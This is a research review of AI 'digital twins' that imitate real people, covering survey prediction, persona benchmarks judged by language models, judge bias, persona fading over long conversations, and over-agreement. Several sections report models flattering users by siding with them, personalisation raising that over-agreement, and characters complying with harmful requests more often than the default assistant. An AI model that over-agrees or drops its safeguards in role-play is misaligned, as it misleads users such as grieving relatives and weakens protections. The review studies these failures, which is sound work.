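The reason for this effect is less clear. In SocSci210, one fine-tuned model reached an R² of 7.57 per cent on the studies in its training data but only 0.73 per cent on new ones, where an ordinary model without this training scored 1.77 per cent. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model how people had answered particular questions, and little of this carried over. Peng and colleagues also noticed that their fine-tuned model followed instructions less well. These results do not show that fine-tuning must fail, because there are only two such comparisons of item-specific views and few details of how one of the models was trained.

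### Questions that suit the available information

The one-tenth figure is an average, and results varied widely between questions. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about whether participants themselves supported particular policies, the copies recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variation through item-specific views, about a quarter of the stable part. On 29 questions outside the policy task, they recovered 0.4 points, less than a hundredth of the stable part, although people's views were almost as stable there.

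A likely reason is that the records include party and ideology, which predict a person's view of a tax or a health policy much better than their response to a puzzle about probabilities. ANES, the election survey, also had the highest R² of the four datasets, even with a model as old as GPT-3. But within the Megastudy, Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others.

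Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested copies on personality questionnaires and also found that the relevance of the information mattered more than its amount. Copies did best with everything known about a person, but they did nearly as well with a selection of answers related to the trait in question. They did much worse with demographics alone.

Interviews may succeed for the same reason. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a retitled late-2026 revision of Park and colleagues' paper, reports that the interviews directly state the answers to about one in ten survey questions and give some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The researchers had already removed 27 survey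 questions that closely resembled ones in the interview.

The revised version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the best evidence so far that a copy can represent an individual. Copies given both the interview and the person's other survey answers matched that person 73 per cent of the time, and matched a generic copy with no personal information 64 per cent of the time. Copies given only demographics were closer to the generic copy than to the person, matching them 75 and 61 per cent of the time respectively. Participants matched their own answers 80 per cent of the time when they repeated the survey.

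These copies also predicted personality better than the average did. On a five-point scale, predicting the average trait score for everyone was off by 0.65 points. Copies given demographics did no better, but copies given the interview and survey answers were off by only 0.47. The participants' own second answers differed from their first by 0.30. In games played for real money, however, no prompted copy was reliably closer to people's choices than the average was.

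Fine-tuning worked better here too. A smaller open model was trained to predict participants' answers from their interviews and surveys. Its answers were closer to the human ones in spread and pattern than those of the prompted Claude copies, and it did as well as those copies on personality. But in the money games it gave almost everyone the same answer. This is an example of mode collapse, in which a model narrows to a few typical outputs where many would be acceptable.

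Park and colleagues' study differs from Ahn and colleagues' in several ways. Park and colleagues used a newer model and let participants speak freely for two hours, and their copies with survey data predicted some General Social Survey answers from others in the same survey. They also measured exact agreement, which is more lenient than Ahn and colleagues' R² on deviations. Applying Ahn and colleagues' method to the Claude copies would show how much of the 73 per cent is specific to the individual. Three of Park's team have since co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, although they designed the study and collected the data before that.

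### Content, style and knowledge

A copy may need very little of a person's wording to predict their opinions. Park and colleagues replaced the interview transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but removed the participants' way of speaking. Accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. Deleting a random 80 per cent of each transcript reduced it to 67.1 per cent.

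Zhang and Ma found the reverse problem when they had copies write free text in English and Chinese. Richer profiles brought the content closer to what the participants expressed, but differences remained in language and in what was particular to each person.

Copies also tend to know too much. Zhang and Ma repeated a classic experiment in which people estimate the number of African countries after seeing a high or low number, which pulls their guesses towards it. Three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, in 93 to almost 100 per cent of cases. In a scenario about a vaccine with a small risk, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse it, but only 0.2 to 9.4 per cent of the copies did, depending on the model. Peng and colleagues likewise found that copies tended to have perfect knowledge, for example of the fees that shops charge. Park and colleagues found a related problem in money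 games, where copies chose the option that maximised earnings more often than people did. Giving the copies more information about the person did not fix this.

Zhang and Ma also tried to give the copies' answers the same spread as the human ones, using a statistical adjustment with a random element. The adjusted answers were more like the human answers as a group but matched individuals less well, as with Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned model.

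### Predicting groups

Copies are more useful for studying groups than individual people. In the Megastudy, questions that got higher average answers from people also tended to get higher averages from the copies, with a correlation of 0.77. For single outcomes, the copies' average missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. According to Peng and colleagues, this is about as precise as asking ten randomly chosen people. That is useful for a quick first look at a new question, but few researchers would consider it precise enough for a published survey.

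Copies can also indicate which experiments will work. In 2024, Park and colleagues gave their copies five published experiments, and the copies reproduced the same four results that the human participants did. But they overstated the effects, about fivefold for copies with the fullest information and about eightfold for copies with only demographics, according to the revised version of the paper. A researcher who used these effect sizes to decide how many participants to recruit would recruit far too few.

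Language models match poll results more closely on familiar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, the AI answers came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval and within 1.8 on which party people planned to vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, they were off by as much as 12.8 points. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, so the model may have learned the usual result from its training data. Morris and colleagues work for Verasight, a survey company that supplies human respondents and so has an interest in the outcome.

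The Pew Research Center, a non-profit polling organisation, similarly found that copies estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). Smith's companion analysis, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that the copies also caricatured the population by exaggerating differences between groups and making some opinions appear nearly universal. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested 18 models on Americans' policy opinions and also found that results were weak for subgroups and that predictions depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

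### Replacing some of the respondents

Researchers might also survey fewer people and use copies to fill in answers for the rest. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, worked out when this is possible. Their method uses the surveyed people's answers to correct the copies' average error, then adds the copies' predictions for people who were not surveyed. The corrected estimate becomes more precise only if the copies can predict who answers higher or lower than others in the same experimental group.

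Let ρ be the correlation between the copies' answers and the people's, after subtracting each group's average. Even with unlimited copies, the variance of the estimate falls by at most a fraction ρ². With a correlation of 0.1, the survey therefore needs at most 1 per cent fewer respondents.

Across 12 experiments in Twin-2K-500, the median correlation was 0.028. One experiment tested whether people respond differently to the same choice when its outcomes are described as gains or as losses. The copies reproduced this effect well, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 for people. But the correlation was 0.003, so the copies' answers gave essentially no indication of which people would answer higher or lower than the rest of their group. The highest correlation, 0.260, came from an experiment in which the copies' average effect went in the wrong direction.

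Wang and colleagues then considered a study that had recruited only 90 per cent of its intended participants. To make up the missing tenth, ρ² must exceed 0.10, which means a correlation of at least 0.316. The correlation was too low in all 12 experiments, and the method failed in all 500 simulated attempts for each one.

In another, more favourable test, American Democrats and Republicans estimated how negatively the other party viewed them. The copies' prompts included party membership, which bears directly on the answers. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, had an average correlation of 0.222. The largest saving for any model was 6.9 per cent, even under ideal conditions.

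Human answers were more useful for correcting the averages. GPT-5.4's estimates started about 26 points away from the original survey's results. Correcting them with answers from 115 human respondents reduced the gap to about 7 points, and using 500 respondents reduced it to under 4. But adding the copies often made the estimate less precise than one based on the same human answers alone.

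## Benchmarks scored by other language models

A program can easily check a copy's survey answers by counting how many match the person's. Free replies are harder to check because the same message could get many good answers, and human readers are slow and expensive. Most persona benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that anyone can run on a new model, therefore use another language model, called the judge, to score the replies.

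### How a persona benchmark works

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest of these benchmarks, pairs messages with a person's real replies. The model under test receives 15 to 30 of the person's earlier messages and a new message to answer. In the multiple-choice test, it picks the real reply out of four. In the other two tests, it writes a reply, which GPT-5 judges. For the matching test, GPT-5 has to pick out the person's real reply from among three wrong ones, using the model's reply as the guide. For the scoring test, GPT-5 compares the model's reply with the real one in opinion, logic and style, and gives a mark from 1 to 5.

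The questions come from 2,000 users of a Chinese microblog, 2,500 users of Telegram channels and the characters of eight novels. The paper's total is 4,553 personas, which suggests that 53 are characters and about 4,500 are real people.

GPT-5 also labelled each real reply with the abilities needed to reproduce it. These cover content (opinion, memory and reasoning) and form (vocabulary, tone and syntax). In one example of reasoning, a user inferred from a snowless roof that the house opposite was well heated, and later used the width of a river channel to argue about an accident on the ice. The vocabulary label is supposed to require an expression peculiar to the person, but the paper's example is a common exclamation equivalent to "OMG".

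### TwinVoice's scores

| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, microblog (%) | 34.9 | 46.9 | 53.9 |
| Multiple choice, Telegram (%) | 41.2 | 77.4 | 84.4 |
| Multiple choice, novels (%) | 66.3 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| Multiple choice, average (%) | 47.5 | 71.2 | 76.2 |
| Matching, average (%) | 37.4 | 48.5 | 47.9 |
| Scoring, average (1 to 5) | 2.03 | 2.13 | 2.12 |

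Random guessing would score 25 per cent in the first two tests. GPT-5 beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, by 24 percentage points at choosing the real reply, but by a tenth of a mark at writing one. A mark of 2 means a major failure in opinion, logic or style. As with authorship, the newer models improved much more at recognising a person than at imitating one in writing.

The low marks partly reflect how unpredictable people are. Marta could answer a question about her weekend in a dozen ways, but the judge compares the copy's answer only with the one she sent. Du and colleagues did not collect second replies from the same people, so the benchmark has no equivalent of the test-retest ceiling, which measures how consistently people repeat their own answers.

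Models may have earned the high multiple-choice scores by spotting which option a human wrote, without learning anything about the person. A language model wrote the wrong options for the novels, and the paper describes the Telegram options in one place as real messages and in another as GPT-5's work. Recent models have some ability to recognise human text. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which asks models to pick the conversation between humans out of a pair, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 per cent of the time. The wrong options for the microblog are real replies by other users, so the microblog scores of 47 and 54 per cent are the better guide to how well these models recognised individuals.

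According to the results section, models did best on vocabulary and opinion and worst on tone and memory. The abstract also names memory as a weak point but lists syntax instead of tone, including in the final version that Du and colleagues published in 2026.

The human baseline is weaker than it sounds. Three annotators answered 50 of the microblog questions and were right 64 per cent of the time on average, or 66 per cent by majority vote. GPT-5 scored 60 per cent on the same questions. That is only three fewer correct answers than the majority vote, a difference that could easily be luck. The annotators also knew the microbloggers only from the posts in front of them, and friends might do much better.

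### Tests with newer models

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) included TwinVoice in a set of ten tests. GPT-5.4 scored 0.64. An open model with eight billion weights scored 0.43, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model on marks for its own attempts, raised this only to 0.47. When the judge also wrote comments and the model learned from drafts revised in response to them, the score reached 0.61. Training can therefore bring a small model close to a leading one on this test. The mix of questions may differ from the original, so these scores cannot show whether GPT-5.4 improves on GPT-5.

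Other benchmarks use more realistic situations. *PersonaArena* (2026) builds personas from social-media posts, places them in multi-turn conversations and has a group of judges debate the scores. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tests newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as simulated users. The added realism is an improvement, but the scores still depend on the judge.

### How well judges agree with people

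Du and colleagues had the three annotators repeat some of the judge's work on 50 items per test. In the matching test, agreement between GPT-5 and the annotators was 0.65, compared with 0.67 among the annotators themselves. The measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With four equally common options, a kappa of 0.65 means that two raters choose the same option about 74 per cent of the time. For the marks from 1 to 5, the correlation was 0.59 between the judge and the annotators and 0.61 among the annotators. So GPT-5 agreed with the annotators about as well as another annotator would. But the judge and the annotators followed the same instructions, so they could agree even if those instructions were faulty.

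In *Video2Roleplay*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to speak as people who appear in social-media videos. Two OpenAI models judged its replies and gave it an average of 72 out of 100, against 77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when human participants chose the reply that seemed closer to a real blogger's, they picked the small model 84 times and Gemini 52 times, and were unsure 11 times. The judges also rated the small model higher on human likeness, the measure closest to what the participants were asked, but their average included qualities such as fluency and accuracy, which can offset a low score for human likeness. The test had only 21 questions, and Zhang and colleagues were testing their own model.

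There is little evidence from people who know the person being imitated. In the private-message study, friends recognised the real replies better than strangers did. Like the strangers, a language model that judges from a profile lacks a friend's familiarity with the person.

*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used recorded video calls between strangers, who afterwards rated how much they liked each other. A language model read each transcript and a description of one participant, then estimated that person's rating. Averaged over the two participants, its estimates correlated at 0.32 with the real ratings. The participants' average rating was 6.0 out of 7, while the model's was about 4.4. Ye and colleagues also cite research on the same recordings in which judges' ratings of how well a conversation went agreed only moderately with the participants'. Liking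 someone is different from recognising a friend's way of writing, but both results suggest that a transcript leaves out much of what the participants know.

### Do judges prefer machine-written text?

A language model acting as a judge might favour text like its own. *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark of 100 mostly fictional characters, allows a rough test of this. Both GPT-4 and human annotators compared replies by various models with replies GPT-4 had written in character. GPT-4 preferred one Chinese model's replies to its own 36 per cent of the time, while the humans preferred them 52 per cent of the time, as one would expect if GPT-4 favoured its own writing. Across all 13 comparisons, however, GPT-4 preferred the other model less often than the humans did in six and more often in seven. These results show no consistent bias, although some of the other models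 had been trained on text by GPT-4 or a related model, which would make a bias harder to detect.

TwinVoice leaves the question open too. GPT-5 narrowly led Claude Sonnet 4 when GPT-5 was the judge, but trailed by five points in multiple choice, which had no judge. GPT-5 may have favoured its own replies, or it may be better at writing replies than at choosing them. A direct test would mix the person's real replies with the copy's, hide which is which, and compare the judge's choices with those of the person's friends.

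### What the rubrics reward

The criteria that judges apply to personas tend to treat a catchphrase as a sign of success. Wang and colleagues applied the same preference when choosing characters. They asked GPT-4 for characters with very distinct speech, adding that "it would be even better if this person has a catchphrase". GPT-4 then listed each character's catchphrases for use in the prompt. When GPT-4 judged the replies, its instructions included "The more distinctive the speaking style, the better", which places no limit on exaggeration.

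A copy of a real person can be too distinctive, though this may not be a problem for a fictional villain. Later rubrics are less blunt, but they still have no explicit penalty for overusing catchphrases. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a reply matches "the character's typical tone patterns and catchphrases", and reserve the top marks for replies that reflect these accurately. The TwinVoice rubric lists "a missing catchphrase" as an example of a small fault that lowers a mark from 5 to 4, but does not mention an unnecessary one. Its judge is also given the person's real reply, so it could still mark down a phrase that the real reply lacks.

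Human reviewers of the *RoleLLM* data failed a reply in which Sheldon Cooper, a physicist in a television comedy, lists three plastic objects and adds "Bazinga!" They accepted the style but did not think the reply embodied the character correctly and elegantly. The catchphrase seems to have bothered them, though the paper gives no reason and the problem may have been something else. The reviewers passed two replies by Hans Landa, a film villain, to a request for five French writers, although both begin by declaring that he loves rumors. One such opening might seem like a joke, but the repetition looks like a habit of the model's.

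### A phrase in 24 of 60 replies

Suppose that Marta says "not on my bus" about things she disapproves of in 3 of 60 replies. Her copy, answering the same 60 messages, uses the phrase in 24. The judge has a profile that lists the phrase, and it scores one reply at a time.

Each of the 24 replies contains a real expression of Marta's in a place where it makes sense, so each gets 5 out of 5. If the judge also gives 5 to good replies without the phrase, the copy gets full marks overall. If it deducts a point for a missing catchphrase, the copy averages

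(24 × 5 + 36 × 4) / 60 = 4.40

A second copy that uses the phrase as rarely as Marta does would average

(3 × 5 + 57 × 4) / 60 = 4.05

A caricature scores higher than a more faithful copy, and a copy that used the catchphrase "not on my bus" in every reply would get a perfect score. Developers who train a model to raise these scores would be training it to exaggerate, which is one of several possible causes of overused catchphrases.

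A more capable judge would not solve this, because any of the 24 replies could be one of the three in which Marta would have used the phrase.

### Comparing phrase rates

The remedy is to count. The experimenter sets aside some of the person's writing that the copy has never received, has the copy answer the same messages, and compares how often each phrase occurs:

rate ratio = (copy's replies with the phrase / copy's replies) / (person's replies with the phrase / person's replies)

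For Marta, the ratio is (24/60) / (3/60), or 8. A faithful copy would have a ratio near 1, and one that avoids her expressions would be below 1. The person's writing used for the comparison has to be kept out of the prompt, because the samples in the prompt may happen to contain a phrase unusually often. Using the same messages for the person and the copy keeps a difference in subject from looking like a difference in style.

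Differences in phrase counts can also arise by chance. If Marta and her copy used the phrase equally often, a split at least as lopsided as 24 to 3 would occur about once in 400,000 trials, assuming that each message is independent. A split of 6 to 3 would be weak evidence of a difference. Reliably detecting a true rise from 5 to 10 per cent takes roughly 430 messages from each side. A search through thousands of phrases will also produce many false alarms, so the experimenter should find suspicious phrases in one half of the replies and test them in the other.

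A high ratio shows that the model overuses the phrase. Checking whether it does so for everyone requires the same count for its imitations of other people.

Some researchers already measure whole collections of text. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) scores how much a model's continuations of the same conversation vary and how closely its output as a whole resembles human text. Such scores can show that a model repeats itself, but they don't identify which phrases it repeats or whether a particular person uses them too.

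Ye and colleagues had copies of the people in the recorded calls talk to each other, in 1,420 simulated calls for each version of the copies. They then counted the calls in which a speaker repeated a whole sentence of at least four words. This never happened in the real calls. It happened in 6 per cent of calls between copies that had only a prompt, and in 74 per cent of calls between copies fine-tuned on the participants' speech with a single LoRA add-on shared by everyone. The fine-tuned copies' calls also predicted less accurately how much the real people liked each other, with a correlation of 0.13 instead of 0.28.

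## Long conversations: fading personas and over-agreement

Most tests of copies end after one reply or a few minutes of chat, but people may use a copy as an adviser or companion for weeks. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students in the United States each sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages over two weeks, all in one continuous conversation. In a conversation that long, a persona can fade into the model's default voice, and the copy may side with the user where the real person would disagree.

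### A hundred rounds in character

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues measured fading in seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models with 4 to 49 billion weights. The models played eight fictional characters, such as Gaston, the conceited hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, and the vampire Lestat. Each conversation had 102 rounds of one user message and one reply. In interview conversations, the user asked about the character's childhood, work and favourite books. In task conversations, the user sent requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

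The researchers also had more than a thousand test questions for each character, covering its personality and past, ordinary tasks and harmful requests. Holding a new hundred-round conversation for every question would have cost too much, so they cut off each finished conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first round to the end, and asked every question at each point. Another language model scored the answers, and also scored the replies within the conversations for knowledge, style and staying in character.

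By round 7 of task conversations, these three scores were significantly lower than at the start, and they never recovered. In interviews, they were significantly lower only in the last rounds. Every interview question brings up the character, unlike a task such as a request for shortbread. The particular requests probably didn't cause the decline, because the researchers ran each conversation twice with the messages in a different order. The description of the character also stayed in the model's input, since no conversation filled more than three quarters of the available space. Larger models lost less of the persona, but the loss was still significant.

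As the characters faded, they became more like the default assistant. The models' personality scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no persona. The researchers used software to find word combinations that distinguished a character's replies from the default ones. When Gemini played Gaston, these included "magnificent" and the pair "Gaston" and "fights", which probably comes from a catchphrase in his description, "No one fights like Gaston". The default replies' combinations included "As an AI". Over the conversations, the characters' combinations became rarer and the default ones more common. By the last round, the software found 41 per cent fewer distinguishing combinations than at the start (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 46).

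Refusals changed in the same direction. At first the characters complied with harmful requests more often than the default assistant did, but they came to refuse about as often as it did. After 102 rounds of interview, one model playing Lestat answered a question about drugs with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant". The scoring model's judgements matched a human checker's on 98 per cent of refusals, so this result is fairly reliable. The characters also seemed to get better at ordinary tasks as they faded, but on those tasks the two sets of judgements matched little more than by chance.

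Almost no ordinary chatbot conversation lasts a hundred rounds, though some do last seven. All eight characters were also famous. A copy of a private person might fade sooner, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test one.

### Why personas fade, and what slows it

One explanation is that the opening instruction loses influence as text accumulates. For each new token, a language model gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much it affects the result. In the standard design, these weights add up to 1:

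weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the relevance score of token i. If all the scores were equal, a description of 200 tokens would get half the weight in a text of 400 tokens, but only 0.25% in a text of 80,000. Real scores differ, and a model can score the description highly, but the description still shares the total weight with more text as the conversation grows.

Li and colleagues suggested this explanation in 2024. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), they found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. They also designed a version of the formula that guarantees the opening instruction a minimum share of the weight. This is the most direct way to test the explanation because it changes the weights without changing the words.

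Another way is to repeat the description later in the conversation, which should bring the persona back. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tried this in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four language models rated 18 symptoms of ADHD from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 54.

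| Treatment | Score at the start | Score at the end | Reduction in the rate of decline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder of the persona | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27 |
| Full description repeated | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38 |
| Correction of specific behaviour | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87 |

The ranges cover two treatment schedules, one fixed and one in which treatment was given only when the score had moved far enough. Neither schedule was better overall. The last column leaves out the early part of the conversation, when the scores fell steeply before any treatment began.

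The program removed each reminder or description after one reply. On the fixed schedule, scores stayed roughly level over the four messages after a repeated description and fell by about five points over four messages without one. This is consistent with distance weakening the instruction, although the five-point drop includes the steep early fall.

The most effective treatment used another model as a monitor. It compared the latest rating for each symptom with the first one and wrote two to four sentences telling the student persona what to show more or less of. The 87 per cent figure probably overstates how well this method works, because the monitor used the same 18 ratings that determined the final score. The monitor also tried to match the persona's own early behaviour, but a real student might show fewer symptoms as the conversation moved on. Someone building a copy of a real person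 could instead give the monitor counts of that person's habits, such as the phrase rates described earlier.

Reminders may also help for reasons unrelated to the persona. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of long coding sessions, found that a short exchange combining an identity reminder with an example of the required format raised compliance with strict formats by 8.1 percentage points. A placebo exchange with the same structure but no persona worked just as well. Leins and colleagues compared their treatments with no intervention, not with a placebo.

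Training can also help. Leins and colleagues cite Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), who reduced inconsistency by more than 55 per cent by using reinforcement learning to reward consistency over many turns. Unlike repeating a description, this requires access to the model's weights.

The prompt's loss of influence explains why a persona weakens. The default assistant voice that replaces it is usually explained by assistant training, which pulls the model back to that voice. Once one reply uses the default voice, that reply also becomes part of the text the model continues. The survey answers in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* showed that this pull doesn't require a long conversation.

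The default assistant voice can also fade. *The Assistant Axis* tracked models' internal activity during conversations without an assigned persona. The models stayed close to the assistant voice when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that were about philosophy or resembled therapy. The task conversations in *Persistent Personas?* may have brought out the assistant partly because recipes and travel plans are an assistant's usual work. None of these studies ran a more direct test of the training explanation, which would give the same persona to a base model and to the assistant made from it, then compare how fast the persona fades in each.

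### Short prompts and fine-tuning

A persona that a model adopts more deeply at the start might last longer. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how deeply models adopt a persona, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model scores high if it introduces itself as the persona, doesn't describe itself as an AI, and stays in character when the user tells it to stop. A second score, value drift, measures how far the persona shifts the model towards harmful or unethical answers. The personas were Voldemort, Darth Vader and two real people, Joseph Stalin and Marie Curie.

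The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort.

| Method | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt with an instruction to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Only the sentence "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |

A two-sentence prompt thus produced a deeper persona than fine-tuning did, and the results for Stalin were similar. This finding applies only to permissive models, which take on personas readily. With a short prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reached a depth of 0.96 as Voldemort, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.35. Claude seldom refused to answer questions about its identity, but it mostly kept speaking as an assistant. Berczi and colleagues think that Anthropic's training probably suppresses other personas.

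The first two rows show that the name alone was enough for the model to claim to be Voldemort, but most of the change in his answers came from the instruction to answer in character. Neither score measures fidelity. Curie reached a high depth with almost no value drift, so the model spoke as Curie without becoming harmful, but this doesn't show that its answers matched her opinions.

One reader of the post doubted that prompting matches fine-tuning, citing a paper that found a large gap between prompting and well-made fine-tuning on adversarial prompts, which try to break the persona. The reader also asked whether models with 70 billion weights follow such prompts better than models with 8 billion. When Berczi and colleagues had the user ask the model to drop the role, the short prompt held up at least as well as fine-tuning. But they fine-tuned only one model, on two personas, and better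 training might have improved the result.

Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim (2025), in *When Harry Meets Superman*, reached the opposite conclusion with a model of 8 billion weights. They generated conversations between film characters, and judges tried to match each speaker to one of three biographies. With only a prompt, the model tended to capture surface traits and often copied details from the biography, while fine-tuning helped it capture deeper traits. The model did well with unfamiliar topics but less well with unfamiliar partners, as when Harry from *When Harry Met Sally* talked to Superman. A copy trained on chats with friends might therefore do worse with strangers.

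Neither study shows which kind of persona lasts longer. The conversations between film characters had eight turns, and the longest test in *Personascope* had nine. Fine-tuning stores the persona in the weights, so the persona doesn't get further away as the conversation grows and may well fade more slowly. But fine-tuning can cause other problems in long conversations, as with the fine-tuned copies that repeated whole sentences in most of their simulated calls.

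### A test for over-agreement

Over-agreement is a copy's siding with the user where the real person would disagree. To test for it, an experimenter collects claims that the person has publicly rejected and asks the copy about each one neutrally. If the copy already gets the person's opinion wrong, the experimenter drops that claim, because the error shows ignorance and not over-agreement. For the remaining claims, a user asserts what the person rejects, and the experimenter counts how often the copy gives in:

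yield rate = claims on which the copy gives in / claims on which it first gave the person's view

Suppose Marta's copy gives her view on 20 issues, including her opposition to closing the high street. A user then asserts the opposite on each issue, and the copy gives in on nine, a yield rate of 45 per cent. If Marta herself would give in on two, her rate is 10 per cent, and the 35-point difference is over-agreement. The user should also assert some things that Marta does believe, because otherwise a copy that contradicts every assertion would get a perfect score. Repeating the test after 5, 25 and 50 rounds would show whether the copy becomes more compliant over time.

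No such test of a copy of a real person is known. Wellyanto and colleagues review earlier comparisons based on surveys, personality scales and economic games, in which nobody argues with the copy. The evidence therefore comes from studies of invented personas, types of voter, simulated users and ordinary assistants.

### Agreement in role-play

Playing a role can make a model agree less. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 small models with 275 invented personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each persona responded to 4,950 opinions that ended with a question such as "Don't you agree?" A program scored agreement as 1, partial agreement as 0.5 and disagreement as 0.

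In nine of the 13 models, personas with more agreeable personalities agreed more often, but the average persona agreed less than the model did without one. Llama 3.1 8B had an average score of 0.36 without a persona and 0.05 with one.

This is encouraging, but a low score doesn't show that the imitation is faithful. Few real people reject nearly every opinion they hear, and the invented personas had no known views on most of the topics, so nobody can say when they should have agreed. If a role does reduce agreement, a copy may become more agreeable as its persona fades. Measuring agreement and persona strength at the same points in a conversation would test this.

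A persona also seems to give little protection against a user's influence. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had five models comment on 450 American political issues as one of three types of voter: left-wing, centrist or religious conservative. In some conditions the user stated an opinion, a political identity or both. Three language models rated each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

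The persona explained between 11 and 25 per cent of the variation in where the answers fell, depending on the model, but at most 1.3 per cent of the variation in how far the user's information moved them. For example, if a right-wing user moves a model's answers three points to the right, a left-wing persona that would otherwise answer at −6 would answer at about −3. A copy of a real person could likewise start from that person's opinion and still move towards the user's.

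The choice of model may matter more. Without a persona, answers to right-wing and left-wing opinions were 10.3 points apart for Llama 3.3 70B but 1.1 points apart for Qwen3 32B. Kimi K2.5 moved away from the user's opinion, yet it was among the models that shifted most towards the views typical of the user's political group. A copy that knows how its user votes could change its answers before the user has argued for anything. However, these results come from single replies by personas representing types of voter, and a copy given a detailed record of one person's arguments might keep its views more consistently.

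### What the model knows about the user

Many assistants store a profile of the user, and a copy used as a companion would probably need one too. Jain and colleagues tested how such profiles affect agreement, using posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They counted a reply as over-agreeing if it pointed out no wrongdoing. Giving the model a profile drawn from two weeks of a participant's messages raised over-agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

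Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user, since Llama 4 Scout over-agreed 15 per cent more after artificial conversations that contained no information about any participant. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) cites other studies in which models agreed more and more as a user kept challenging them. It also found that the effect of personalisation on whether a model keeps to its own view depends on the model's role.

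Over-agreement also varies by subject. Anthropic figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) show that Claude over-agreed in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Mourners may well raise both subjects with a copy of a dead relative, and over-agreement would misrepresent a relative who used to tell them they were wrong.

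### Simulated and real users

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) offers the closest comparison with real individuals. Huang took real conversations in which a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated, had language models write the user's next message, and compared it with the real one. Among users who replied, 20.5 per cent pushed back after a challenge and 8.2 per cent after an endorsement. One simulator based on a GPT model pushed back more often than people did, at a rate of 27.1 per cent whether the chatbot had challenged or endorsed the user's position.

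That simulator's behaviour depended more than real users' did on whether the chatbot was right. After a challenge, it disputed 49 per cent of the chatbot's positions when they were wrong and 21 per cent when they were right. Real users disputed 24 and 19 per cent. A copy with the same habit would defend a person's correct opinions and give up the mistaken ones, however firmly the real person held them. A test for over-agreement should therefore include some claims the person is wrong about. But another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came close to the real users.

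### Assistant training and remedies

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) calls over-agreement a direct consequence of training models to follow instructions, and warns that it makes simulated people unrealistically friendly. It cites a study in which GPT-4 trusted other players more than people do and became more trusting when a prompt told it to. Tests by Frank's builder, nostalgebraist, fit this explanation. OpenAI's base models showed little or no over-agreement at any size, while two of the company's models with further training over-agreed. But larger base models from Anthropic and Google sided with the user on the same kind of test. Assistant training is probably only one cause of over-agreement, so using a base model may not prevent it.

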